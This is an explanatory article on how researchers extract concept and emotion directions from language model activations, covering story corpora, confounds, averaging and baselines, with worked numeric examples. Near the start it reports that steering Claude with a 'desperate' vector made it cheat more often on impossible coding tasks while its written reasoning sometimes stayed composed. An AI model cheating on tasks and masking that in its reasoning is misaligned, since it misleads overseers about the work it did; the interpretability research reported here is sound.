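# Extracting concept and emotion directions from language model activations: examples, denoising and confidence

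## What a concept direction is and why researchers extract one

A concept direction, or concept vector, is a direction in a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input, that researchers take to represent one idea, such as "afraid", "calm" or "honest". To extract one, researchers usually run a language model on texts that express the idea and on comparison texts, record the activations, and subtract the average for the comparison texts from the average for the texts that express the idea. The result is a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers can compare this list with the model's activations on new text to estimate how strongly the idea is present, or add it to the activations while the model runs to push its output toward the idea.

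Researchers extract concept directions partly because output text can be a poor guide to what happens inside a model. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers added a vector for "desperate" to Claude, the company's language model. Claude then cheated more often on coding tasks with impossible requirements, but in some runs its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical.

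### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a series of layers. Each layer uses a token's current list and the lists of earlier tokens to compute an update, which it adds to the token's list. This running list is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses it to predict the next token. An activation is one token's list at one layer.

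Activations are long lists of numbers, with 1,600 entries each in GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Gemma 2 27B, an openly available Google model with 27 billion parameters, has 46 layers and 4,608 entries per activation (Hollowell, 2026, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*). A story of 200 tokens therefore produces 9,200 activations in that model, or about 42 million numbers. A concept vector summarizes many such stories in 4,608 numbers.

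The stream changes from layer to layer, so a concept vector is specific to one layer of one model. *Explaining Explainability* (2024), a study of concept vectors in image models, warns that vectors for the same concept at different layers may have different effects.

### The arithmetic, with two numbers instead of thousands

A vector is a list of numbers, and a vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on paper. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, by the Pythagorean theorem. The vector (6, 8) is twice as long and points the same way. Dividing either vector by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and keeps only the direction.

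Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or .96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0, which means they are perpendicular, and for (3, 4) and (−3, −4) it is −1. With thousands of entries, unrelated vectors are almost always close to perpendicular. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) raise this point in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* against papers that treat perpendicular concept vectors as a discovery. Two random vectors with 4,608 entries typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of .4, which would be unremarkable in two dimensions, is very unlikely by chance in Gemma.

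Projection measures how far one vector extends along the direction of another. For example, the activation (5, 5) extends 7 units along the direction (0.6, 0.8), because multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 3 + 4 = 7. Seven units along that direction is the vector (4.2, 5.6). Subtracting it from the activation leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the direction. Researchers use the same subtraction to delete a concept from an activation and to remove unwanted components from a concept vector.

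The principal components of a set of vectors are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the set's variation each accounts for. For example, the vectors (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) vary mostly along the rising diagonal. Their squared lengths add up to 40, of which 36 lies along that diagonal, so the first principal component (PC1) is the rising diagonal and accounts for 90% of the variation. The falling diagonal accounts for the other 10%. In a set of emotion vectors, PC1 is the direction along which the emotions differ most.

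### Reading, steering and where the method came from

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) defines the two uses of a concept vector. Probing, or reading, means projecting activations onto the vector to measure how active the concept is in a given context. Steering means adding the vector to the activations to move the model's output toward the concept. Ablation, the counterpart of steering, removes the vector from the activations.

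A direction that reads a concept accurately won't necessarily change the model's behavior. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, compared several ways of finding a direction for "utility" (how good or bad a situation is). Logistic regression, a standard classifier, gave the most accurate readings, but strengthening or suppressing its direction changed the model's behavior little or not at all. So a direction can track a concept in the text without the model relying on it. A high reading is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it may come from a nearby or correlated direction, as Scherbakov and colleagues caution.

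The method began with images. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) trained a linear classifier to separate an image model's activations on pictures of one kind, such as striped ones, from its activations on random pictures. It took the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as a "concept activation vector" and measured how much that direction mattered when the model recognized a zebra. In 2023, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues) steered language models with the difference between the activations on just two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The same year, Zou and colleagues developed the reading and control of concepts into a general program that included six emotions. Later studies used large sets of concepts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and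 steering on 500 concepts each, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used 50 vectors made from single words, and Scherbakov and colleagues had reached 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts by October 2026.

Researchers have studied emotions most closely. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using short stories that the same model had written. They then projected out of each vector the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text. They describe Claude as having "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behavior that are modeled after humans and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. They state that these do not imply subjective experience, and Anthropic says in its summary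 that the work does not show whether language models feel anything. The researchers also expect that the same procedure would yield vectors for hunger or physical soreness, which do not readily apply to a language model, so the method could hardly support a claim that the model feels emotions.

### The assumption that a concept is a direction

Everything so far presupposes that a model stores a concept as a direction. The name for this is the linear representation hypothesis, and *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes it as a sum:

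h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here h is the activation and each c is the vector for one concept present in the text. Suppose "afraid" contributes (2, 0) and "night" contributes (0, 1). A scene with a frightened character at night has the activation (2, 1). If we average the activations over many scenes with frightened characters and subtract the average over scenes without them, we get (2, 0), the vector for "afraid", provided night is equally common in both groups.

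The idea comes largely from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier systems assigned to whole words, in which "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". Even there, the evidence depended on the test. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a set of embeddings, solved 75% of such analogies on one benchmark and under 30% on a larger one. They also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version is false, because researchers have found language models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle and numbers as a spiral. The weak version is easier to defend but gives little help. Evidence that one concept is linear in one model doesn't show that other concepts are, or that the same concept is linear in another model, so strictly each of the 171 emotion words needs its own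 evidence.

How researchers define the concept also matters. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers predicted from its activations whether a square held a black or a white stone with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers used the categories "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy rose to 99% at one of the middle layers. The model represented the board linearly, but in these categories rather than by color. English emotion words could also be the wrong categories, although the success of the vectors in later tests suggests that many of them are at least close.

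Blended emotions are somewhat harder to describe as a sum of emotion vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors for opposed emotions such as joy and sadness have negative cosine similarity, so they partly cancel when added, and a bittersweet scene could give weak readings on both. But Zou and colleagues found separate clusters for mixed emotions, such as simultaneous happiness and sadness, in the activations of LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. This is good evidence that the model distinguishes a blend from its component emotions. It doesn't establish whether the blend lies at the sum of their vectors, because the plotting method preserves neighborhoods better than distances.

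A second difficulty is determining whose emotion the vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues in which they varied two speakers' emotions independently to build one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other party's. The two sets were nearly perpendicular, but whether the speaker was the user, the assistant or an arbitrary "Person 1" made little difference. The original story-based vectors are closer to the current-speaker set. They are also "local", meaning that they represent the emotion relevant to the next stretch of text rather than one character's mood throughout the story.

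The same team looked for a direction that would track a character's lasting mood. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters showed, hid or had no occasion to express an emotion. It identified the correct emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83% of held-out cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7% by chance. It failed on natural documents, where the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. The team concluded that if the model does represent a character's lasting emotion, it probably does so nonlinearly, or implicitly through stored information that it can retrieve at later tokens. A low score on the "sad" direction is therefore poor evidence that the model has stopped representing a character's grief.

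### Three kinds of scale

"Scale" can refer to the number of examples per concept, the number of concepts, or the size of the model. The main studies differ on all three, so it is hard to attribute a better result to any one of them.

| Work | Examples per concept | Concepts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | One pair of prompts | One at a time | GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and others up to 8 billion |
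| Zou and colleagues, emotion study | Over 1,200 scenarios in all | 6 | LLaMA-2-Chat-13B |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | 1,200 stories | 171 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (size not public) |
| Scherbakov and colleagues | 1,000 stories for each side of a pair | 1,036 pairs | Six models of 8 to 9 billion parameters |

The effect of model size is the hardest to isolate. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, ran the 171-emotion procedure on Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, using the same stories for each. But Google trained the two smaller models by distillation, to imitate a larger model, and trained the largest from scratch. A difference between the 9 and 27 billion parameter models could therefore come from either their size or their training method.

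### Two ways a vector can be wrong

The first is sampling error, the part of a vector that would change if researchers drew other texts of the same kind. It shrinks with more examples because the quirks of individual stories average out. Scherbakov and colleagues measured it by extracting the same vector twice from separate sets of stories. Two vectors from 8 stories per side had a cosine similarity of only .39 to .47, while vectors from two halves of the full set of 1,000 had one of .994 to .995. Researchers can also estimate sampling error with the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the stories at random with replacement and recomputes the result each time. In Hollowell's study of the Gemma family, the correlation between PC1 and human ratings of each emotion's pleasantness was .720 in the untuned 27-billion-parameter model, and it varied by only .003 across 1,000 redraws.

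The second is a confound, which is something other than the concept that differs between the two groups of texts and so enters the vector. If every frightened scene in the earlier example takes place at night and every comparison scene by day, the subtraction gives (2, 1) instead of (2, 0). Its cosine with the true direction is .89, and adding more stories of the same kind does not raise it. The bootstrap can't detect the error because every resample has the same difference between night and day. Comparing directions from two halves of the data doesn't reveal it either, since both contain the same error and will agree almost perfectly.

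Both problems were apparent from the start. Kim and colleagues noted that even a randomly chosen set of pictures produces a vector, so they retrained each concept vector against fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and discarded those with inconsistent effects. Retraining guards against chance effects of the sample, but it doesn't remove other concepts that regularly appear in the example pictures. When they sorted pictures of stripes by their "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because pictures of CEOs contain suits. *Explaining Explainability* later described such vectors as "entangled" with other concepts.

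Sofroniew and colleagues say their emotion vectors likely still have some confounds, even after cleaning. In the replication on Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell notes that the vectors capture emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction, which may differ from emotion in other writing. He also found that at least 52% of them reach their highest value in natural text on tokens with no conceptual content of their own. Adding more stories from the same source would not fix either problem.

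Using stories from different writers can help. Scherbakov and colleagues had two language models write their texts, and vectors from one model's stories separated concept from opposite almost perfectly in the other's. This rules out one writer's quirks as the main source of the signal, but not habits both writers share or effects of their common instructions. Adding concepts helps in a narrower way. Sofroniew and colleagues subtract the average over all 171 emotions from each one, which cancels whatever all the stories have in common, such as being short fiction, but not what tends to accompany a particular emotion. If Claude tends to set its lonely stories in kitchens, the vector for "lonely" will partly represent kitchens, even if it is extracted from a larger model using the same stories.

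## Choosing the concepts and the texts that express them

The choice of texts determines much of what a vector represents, because any confound in the texts becomes part of the vector.

### The list of words

Sofroniew and colleagues started from 171 words, which they describe only as diverse. The list includes clusters of near-synonyms (afraid, frightened, scared, terrified) and some words that many people would call traits or bodily states, such as "obstinate", "greedy" and "sleepy".

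The choice of emotions affects every vector, because the researchers subtract the grand mean, the average over all the emotions, from each one. Adding ten more words for anger would pull the grand mean toward anger and push every vector slightly away from anger. The existing list leans toward unpleasant emotions. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found 93 of the 171 vectors on the unpleasant side of PC1. He checked whether the model or the list was responsible, using human pleasantness ratings, which exist for 161 of the words. Based on the ratings, 101 of these words should have fallen on the unpleasant side, but only 88 did, so the lean comes from the list.

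The list's 171 words give fewer than 171 clearly separate concepts because some are near-synonyms. In Gemma, for example, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of .987.

### The grid of stories

The team also wrote 100 topics, each a one-line premise such as "A neighbor wants to install a fence" or "A tenant receives an eviction notice". Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 12 stories, each about a paragraph long, for every combination of topic and emotion. This produced 1,200 stories for each of the 171 emotions, or 205,200 in all.

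Claude was prompted to write stories about a character who is feeling the emotion. Each story had to start fresh and avoid repeating phrases, and the set had to mix first-person and third-person narration. Claude could not use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, and could convey the emotion only through actions, physical sensations and body language, dialogue and tone of voice, thoughts, and the situation. Without this ban, the vector for "afraid" might mostly represent the word "afraid". The ban covers only the story's own emotion, so a story can still name other emotions. For example, one of the published "desperate" stories mentions the fear on another character's face.

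The advantage of having the model under study write the stories is that they contain what it associates with each emotion. But the same associations shape both the text and how the model processes it, and Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting vectors may lean toward stereotyped or explicit expressions of emotion. Hollowell kept Claude as the writer when he studied Gemma. If each model had written its own stories, a difference between their vectors could easily have come from the stories instead of from how the models process them.

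### What the grid cancels

Because every emotion appears with every topic, the topics drop out of the comparison. The average activation for emotion e and topic t can be written as a sum:

a(e,t) = m + E(e) + T(t) + I(e,t)

Here m is what all the stories share, E is what the emotion contributes, T is what the topic contributes, and I is what appears only when a particular emotion is combined with a particular topic. Every emotion's average covers the same 100 topics, so it contains the same average of T. Subtracting the grand mean removes both m and that average. This leaves E(e) plus the average of I(e,t) over the topics, each minus its own average over all the emotions.

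Suppose there are only two topics, an eviction and a fence, and two emotions, "afraid" and "calm". An eviction adds (0, 8) to the activation, a fence adds nothing, "afraid" adds (2, 0) and "calm" adds (−2, 0). If half the stories for each emotion involve an eviction, the averages are (2, 4) for "afraid" and (−2, 4) for "calm". Subtracting the grand mean, (0, 4), gives the correct vector for "afraid", (2, 0). If the writer chooses the topics instead, and three quarters of the "afraid" stories but only a quarter of the "calm" ones involve an eviction, the averages become (2, 6) and (−2, 2). The grand mean stays the same, so the vector for "afraid" becomes (2, 2), and half of its squared length comes from evictions.

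The grid prevents this by forcing some unlikely combinations. In one published "calm" story, a man learns that a flood has cancelled his surprise party and goes back to his reports. Such stories help separate the emotion from the events that usually cause it.

### What it leaves in

A topic fixes only the premise, and Claude adapted the rest of the plot to the emotion. In one premise, a person finds a hidden letter in a used book. In an "afraid" story that fits it, the letter threatens to expose someone over a husband's death. A "calm" story would be unlikely to contain such a letter. If frightened characters tend to meet threats and crimes across all 100 topics, these become part of the vector for "afraid". One could argue that they belong there because danger is part of what fear is about, but this is harder to argue for a habit of style.

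The published samples show such habits. Four of the five "surprised" stories mention a slack jaw or an open mouth, two of the five "nervous" characters wipe their palms on their jeans, and three of the five "calm" stories describe knife strokes, breathing or a voice as "even". But trembling hands appear in stories for at least six emotions, so subtracting the grand mean should remove much of their contribution.

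Hollowell's results suggest that much of the structure in the emotion vectors comes from the stories' vocabulary, even though the stories never name their emotion. He repeated the extraction using only Gemma's token embeddings, before any layer had run, so that each emotion's vector was just an average over the words in its stories. "Afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of .960. PC1 correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at .48, compared with .72 at the layer he used for his main results. Arousal, or how activated an emotion is, was the exception. Its correlation rose from .18 with the embeddings to .67 at the main layer, so the model's layers contributed most of it.

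### Checking that the stories fit their labels

Sofroniew and colleagues checked the stories by reading ten randomly chosen stories for each of thirty emotions. They report that the stories contained the intended emotion, but not how many people read them or how many stories failed the check.

They did not release the corpus, so Hollowell regenerated all 205,200 stories using the same version of Claude and the published prompt. He then coded a sample of the same design, with ten stories from each of thirty randomly chosen emotions. Of these 300 stories, 298 clearly showed their emotion. One "exasperated" story implied the feeling through the situation but never portrayed it, and one "perplexed" story portrayed guilt instead. None of the 300 used its own emotion word or an obvious variant of it.

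Hollowell coded every story himself, so we don't know whether a second reader would agree. Even so, wrong labels are probably a minor problem. At this failure rate, about 8 of an emotion's 1,200 stories would be mislabeled, which would barely change the average. If his judgments are sound, the sample is also large enough to make a failure rate above 2.5% unlikely.

Confirming a label is much easier than guessing it, though. A reader who accepts a story as "afraid" would probably also accept "scared" or "terrified", so a 99% pass rate doesn't show that the stories distinguish all 171 words. It doesn't rule out confounds either, because a story in which a slack jaw signals surprise passes the check.

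### Other sources of text

Using human writing avoids the habits of a language model. GoEmotions (Demszky et al., 2020) is a large set of Reddit comments that human raters labeled with 27 emotions or as neutral. The commenters chose their own topics, however. People tend to write grateful comments in reply to help and angry ones about whatever angers them, so subject matter enters the vectors, as evictions did in the example above. Comments are also short, which leaves little text to average over, and many name the feeling outright.

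Matched scenarios keep the event the same while the emotion changes. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, which makes 480 events described without emotion words. The researchers told LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to respond to each event with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust in turn. They recorded the activation at the last token of each input and subtracted the average over the six versions of the same event. This gives the same directions as subtracting the grand mean when every event has all six versions, and it still removes the event's own contribution when some versions are missing.

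Steering the model with the resulting vectors, without any instruction about emotion, produced the intended emotion in 91% of responses to a separate set of events. However, the instruction used during extraction had named the emotion, and a simple classifier could already separate the six emotions perfectly at the first layer. This suggests that the vectors partly represent the wording of the instruction.

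The easiest text to write is a short prompt that only names the concept. For the word vectors in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gave Claude the request "Tell me about" followed by a word. He recorded the activation at the last token before the reply (the colon that introduces the assistant's turn) and subtracted the average activation for other words. The paper also uses pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. For example, subtracting the activation for an ordinary prompt from the activation for the same prompt in capital letters gives an "all caps" vector.

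A single prompt can yield a meaningful vector. Lindsey added vectors made this way to Claude's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, and Anthropic's production models reported no injected thought in any of 100 trials without one. But with only one prompt there is nothing to average over, so the word's other associations stay in the vector. For emotions, the direction involved when a model is about to explain fear could also differ from the one involved when it is writing about a frightened person.

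### Two models, two sets of stories

If the vectors reflect the habits of the model that wrote the stories, changing that model should change the results. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* with two open models of similar size, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, using nearly the same prompt as the Claude study, and the researchers ran both sets of stories through each model. They averaged the activations, projected out the main directions of variation in 40 neutral stories, and correlated the first two principal components with human ratings of valence (pleasantness) and arousal. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer.

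| Model reading | Model that wrote the stories | Valence (PC1) | Arousal (PC2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | .72 (layer 23) | .21 (layer 1) |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | .76 (layer 31) | .45 (layer 26) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | .79 (layer 13) | .20 (layer 40) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | .83 (layer 16) | .43 (layer 36) |

In all four combinations, the valence figures were close to the .81 that Sofroniew and colleagues reported for Claude. For both models, the arousal figures were about twice as high with Gemma's stories as with the Apertus stories. All these figures are inflated because each comes from the best of 31 or 40 layers, but this makes the low arousal figures for the Apertus stories more telling, since no layer did better.

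Apertus-8B also did better with Gemma's stories, so the pattern can't be explained by each model doing best with its own stories. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in bodily signs of excitement, but they have not tested this. Apertus's stories are also longer on average, at 215 words (ranging from 65 to 665) compared with 144 for Gemma's (ranging from 81 to 298).

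Chance could also explain part of the gap. Each writer has only one set of stories, with nine per emotion, and in experiments by Scherbakov and colleagues, two vectors made from eight stories per side agreed only weakly. Getting better results from the same set in both models doesn't rule out chance, because both models were given the same stories and any quirk of the sample would affect both. Nine stories also can't cover the 100 topics in each set, so different emotions came with different topics, and topic no longer cancels exactly. Valence still showed up despite this, which is encouraging.

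Hollowell got an arousal correlation of .67 using stories written by Claude. This fits the idea that the corpus matters, although he also used a larger model and far more stories.

The models differed more in where valence appeared. In Apertus-8B, the correlation was close to zero through the first half of the layers and then rose sharply. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaked early and fell sharply after layer 16. Sofroniew and colleagues took their vectors from about two-thirds of the way through Claude. At that depth in Gemma-4-E4B, layer 28, the correlation was .02 with one set of stories and .10 with the other. A researcher who copied their choice of depth would have concluded, probably wrongly, that the model doesn't organize emotions by pleasantness. The main axis of variation had changed by then, but the overall arrangement of the emotions stayed similar, so pleasantness may have remained on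 another axis.

### Seven sources for six emotions

A correlation with human ratings measures whether the emotions are in roughly the right order, but not whether two sources give the same vectors. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors from seven sources directly. It used three models that accept images as well as text, each with about 8 billion parameters, and the same six emotions as Wang and colleagues. Three of the sources were sets of stories by different language models, with 1,200 stories per emotion. The other four were two collections of real faces, AffectNet and RAF-DB, and two sets of generated images, one of portraits and one of scenes.

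For the same emotion in the same model, the agreement was as follows:

- Vectors from two sets of stories had a cosine similarity of .60 to .71.
- Vectors from two sets of images had one of .30 to .68.
- A vector from stories and a vector from images had one of .15 to .31.

All of these are far above the near-zero value for unrelated directions. But the figure for stories is low given the number of stories, since vectors from two halves of Scherbakov and colleagues' story sets agreed almost perfectly. The comparison is rough because the concepts and models were different, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be sampling error. If two vectors share a part that is equally large in both, and the rest of each is unrelated, a cosine of .7 means that the shared part makes up 70% of the squared length. On that assumption, 30 to 40% of the squared length of a story-based emotion vector is specific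 to the set of stories used. Some of this may come from the cleaning step, since each source had its own neutral texts.

The source also mattered more than the model. Xing and colleagues compared the relative positions of the six emotions by rank-correlating the distances between them. The median correlation was .95 when two models used the same source and .66 when one model used two sources. RAF-DB was the outlier. Its vectors placed disgust near happiness and fear near anger, whereas the other sources tended to place disgust near anger and fear near surprise. Among the 50 test images that scored highest on its "disgust" vector, only 6 to 16% were labeled "disgust", depending on the model, and 32 to 46% were labeled "happiness".

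Yet RAF-DB had the highest average correlation with human arousal ratings of the seven sources, at .89. The three sets of stories scored .28, .55 and .80. These correlations are fragile because they cover only six emotions, and a high one does not guarantee that the vectors are sound.

Discarding unclear examples did not reliably help either. The researchers kept only the stories and images that one of the models, Qwen3-VL, labeled correctly. Arousal agreement rose from below .3 to about .8 for one set of stories but fell from about .8 to about .6 for the set that Qwen3-VL had written itself. For the emotion it recognized least often, Qwen3-VL labeled only 82 of its own 1,200 stories correctly, so the filter removed the rest. This shows that choosing a label can be much harder than confirming one.

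The part of the vectors that the sources share seems to matter most for behavior. Vectors from stories had low cosine similarity with vectors from images, yet changed how the models interpreted photographs of faces about as effectively. Xing and colleagues then aligned the three models' activations and averaged the vectors over all models and sources. They split Qwen3-VL's original vectors into a part within the space of these averages and a remainder. The shared part steered the model slightly better than the whole vector, and the remainder had very little effect. This is a good reason to use several sources, even if each is smaller.

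### What to check before extracting anything

Most of these checks need no access to the model's activations, and all of them cost little compared with interpreting a bad vector later.

- Count the stories for each pairing of emotion and topic after removing duplicates, refusals and faulty output. If some pairings are missing, subtract the average within each topic, or drop the topic for every emotion.
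- Search each emotion's stories for its own word, related forms and close synonyms. In the two sets of stories that Xing and colleagues generated, the emotion word or a related form appeared in 0.14% and 0.85% of the stories they inspected. A rate that low matters little unless the cases belong to one emotion.
- Hide the labels and ask readers, or a model that did not write the stories, to choose the emotion from the full list. Words that they constantly confuse should be merged or treated as one concept.
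- Compare length, narrator and the most distinctive words across emotions. If one gesture marks most of the stories for an emotion, ask for new ones without it.
- Average the model's starting token vectors over the stories, as Hollowell did. If these averages already separate the emotions, a later success at separating them is weak evidence that the model understood anything beyond the vocabulary.
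- Have a second writer produce a smaller set on the same topics, and keep it for comparison.

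## Turning activations into one vector per concept

Once the stories exist, extracting the vectors is mostly a matter of averaging. Sofroniew and colleagues ran Claude over each story and recorded the residual stream at every layer. For one layer, the remaining steps are:

a(s) = the average of h(s,t) over tokens t = 50, 51, … of story s

μ(e) = the average of a(s) over all the stories for emotion e

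g = the average of μ(e) over all the emotions

v(e) = μ(e) − g

Here h(s,t) is the activation at token t of story s, g is the grand mean, and v(e) is the vector for emotion e. Researchers call this method a difference of means. A story of 200 tokens contributes the average of 151 activations. Every story counts equally, regardless of length. Averaging the activations from all of an emotion's stories in one step would give a 400-token story more than twice the weight of a 200-token one.

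### A worked example

Suppose activations had three entries instead of thousands, and the list contained only three emotions. Their grand mean is (3, 6, 2).

| Emotion | Mean activation | Vector after subtracting (3, 6, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | (5, 9, 1) | (2, 3, −1) |
| Sad | (1, 6, 1) | (−2, 0, −1) |
| Calm | (3, 3, 4) | (0, −3, 2) |

The mean activations for "happy" and "sad" have a cosine similarity of .94, although the emotions are opposites. After the subtraction it is −.36.

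Real activations also have a lot in common whatever the text is about. Jeong (2026, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*) ran 20 unrelated neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday", through twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. At the layer Jeong chose for extraction, the average cosine similarity between two sentences' activations ranged from .49 to .997 across models. Unless we subtract what the activations share, the vectors for almost any two concepts would look alike.

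### All the tokens or only the last one

Many words in a sad story have nothing sad about them, so averaging over tokens shortens the emotion's vector without changing its direction. If "sad" adds (−2, 0, −1) at a quarter of the tokens and nothing at the others, its average contribution is (−0.5, 0, −0.25), which points the same way. The contributions of individual words mostly cancel over 1,200 stories. When Sofroniew and colleagues applied the finished vectors to the original stories, the readings were generally highest where the text expressed or implied the emotion.

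They skipped the first 49 tokens because an activation near the start of a story can't yet reflect a threat that appears in the third sentence. This cutoff is a judgment about when the emotion should be apparent in a one-paragraph story, and shorter texts would need a lower one.

The main alternative is to use only the last token, where the model can draw on the whole text. But the activation there also reflects what comes next. Sofroniew and colleagues found that readings at the colon introducing Claude's reply correlated at .87 with readings on the reply itself, compared with .59 for readings at the punctuation ending the user's message. A vector extracted at the colon could therefore partly represent the emotion of the planned reply instead of the emotion in the user's message.

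Reading activations one token earlier or later can greatly change how well the resulting vector steers the model. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) extracted vectors from Llama 3.1 8B using prompts with and without an instruction, such as to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. Every prompt ended with the same four formatting tokens, and the researchers tested vectors taken from each. For fears, steering worked in 74.5% of cases with the first token and in 9 to 12% with the other three. For moods, the first token was the worst of the four at 72.5%, and the best reached 99%. The researchers used a more elaborate estimator than a difference of means but report a similar trend with the simpler method.

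In direct comparisons, averaging mostly beats using the last token, though by a small margin. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 19 rules for combining tokens on 17 concepts, including frustration and legal formality, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The score was the probability that a classifier would rank a passage with the concept above one without it, so .5 is chance. The last token scored .764 and the best rule .780. Plain averaging was among the best rules, and its score varied by less than .009 between models, compared with .026 for the last token. On the six concepts of medium difficulty, the best rule's lead over the last token was larger, between .04 and .11. However, Agarwal trained a new classifier for each rule, so the scores measure how much information about the concept the rule preserves, which isn't quite the same as how good a difference-of-means vector it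 would produce.

The better rule also depends on the concept and the texts. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that averaging worked better than using the last token for vectors representing a language, which is present in every word. It attributes the last token's weakness to its sensitivity to position and punctuation. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) tested difference-of-means directions in two much larger models. On one dataset, averaging the last few tokens or the tokens of the question often matched or slightly beat the last token at middle layers, but on the other, these alternatives were less stable and often did worse.

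Taking the maximum over tokens seems to be a poor choice. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which covers truthfulness and sentiment, it was less accurate in every case than using the last token. However, that test compared ways of reading a text with an existing direction, and none of its variants estimated the direction from all the tokens.

For emotions in short stories, averaging activations across tokens looks like a safer default than using the last token, because the emotion runs through much of the text and the last token is usually a period or a quotation mark.

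### What to subtract

Subtracting the grand mean compares each emotion with all the others. Researchers can also subtract the mean activation for emotionally neutral text, which gives quite different vectors. Suppose neutral text in the example has the mean activation (1, 4, 2). The vectors for "happy", "sad" and "calm" become (4, 5, −1), (0, 2, −1) and (2, −1, 2). Each is the earlier vector plus (2, 2, 0), the mean difference between emotional and neutral text. "Happy" and "sad" now have a cosine similarity of .76 instead of −.36.

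This also affects readings. The mean activation for happy stories, (5, 9, 1), has a higher projection onto the new "sad" vector than the mean for sad stories does, because the vector partly measures whether a text is emotional. With the grand mean, sad stories score highest on "sad".

A shared component of this kind probably explains a puzzling result in an earlier study by the same researcher, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026). Using a neutral baseline and 20 emotions, Jeong found no negative cosine similarity between opposed emotions in any model. Even in the model that separated them best, "happy" and "sad" had a cosine similarity of .32. Jeong suggests that small models may represent emotions differently from large ones, or that their activations are confined to a narrow range of directions. But the neutral baseline alone could produce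 this pattern, even if the model distinguishes the emotions well.

Subtracting the grand mean, on the other hand, guarantees some negative similarities, because the resulting vectors always add up to zero, as in the worked example. If the K vectors also have equal lengths, their average cosine similarity is exactly −1/(K − 1), which is −.006 for 171 emotions. Evidence that the model treats emotions as opposites must therefore come from which pairs are negative, such as joy and sadness in Claude, rather than from the presence of negative values.

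When the list is short, each vector can depend heavily on the other concepts in it. If we drop "calm" from the example, the grand mean becomes (3, 7.5, 1), and the vectors for "happy" and "sad" become (2, 1.5, 0) and (−2, −1.5, 0). They are now exact opposites, although the model and the stories are unchanged. The new "sad" vector has a cosine similarity of only .72 with the old one.

Removing one word from a list of 171 emotions barely changes the other words' vectors, because each word contributes less than 1% of the grand mean. In a list of six, each word contributes a sixth, so a vector for "fear" from a six-emotion study isn't directly comparable with one from the full list. The principal components also depend on the list. When Hollowell refitted them to random sets of 27 emotions in Gemma 2 27B, the median correlation between the second component and human arousal ratings fell from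 .67 to .43.

The best comparison depends on the question. Subtracting the grand mean is better for telling emotions apart, but it removes what they all have in common, so a researcher who wants to detect emotional text of any kind needs the neutral baseline. Subtracting a concept's opposite, as Scherbakov and colleagues did, gives a vector that doesn't depend on which other emotions the study includes. For "happy" and "sad", that vector is (4, 3, 0). However, it represents the contrast between the two and can't show how much each emotion contributed.

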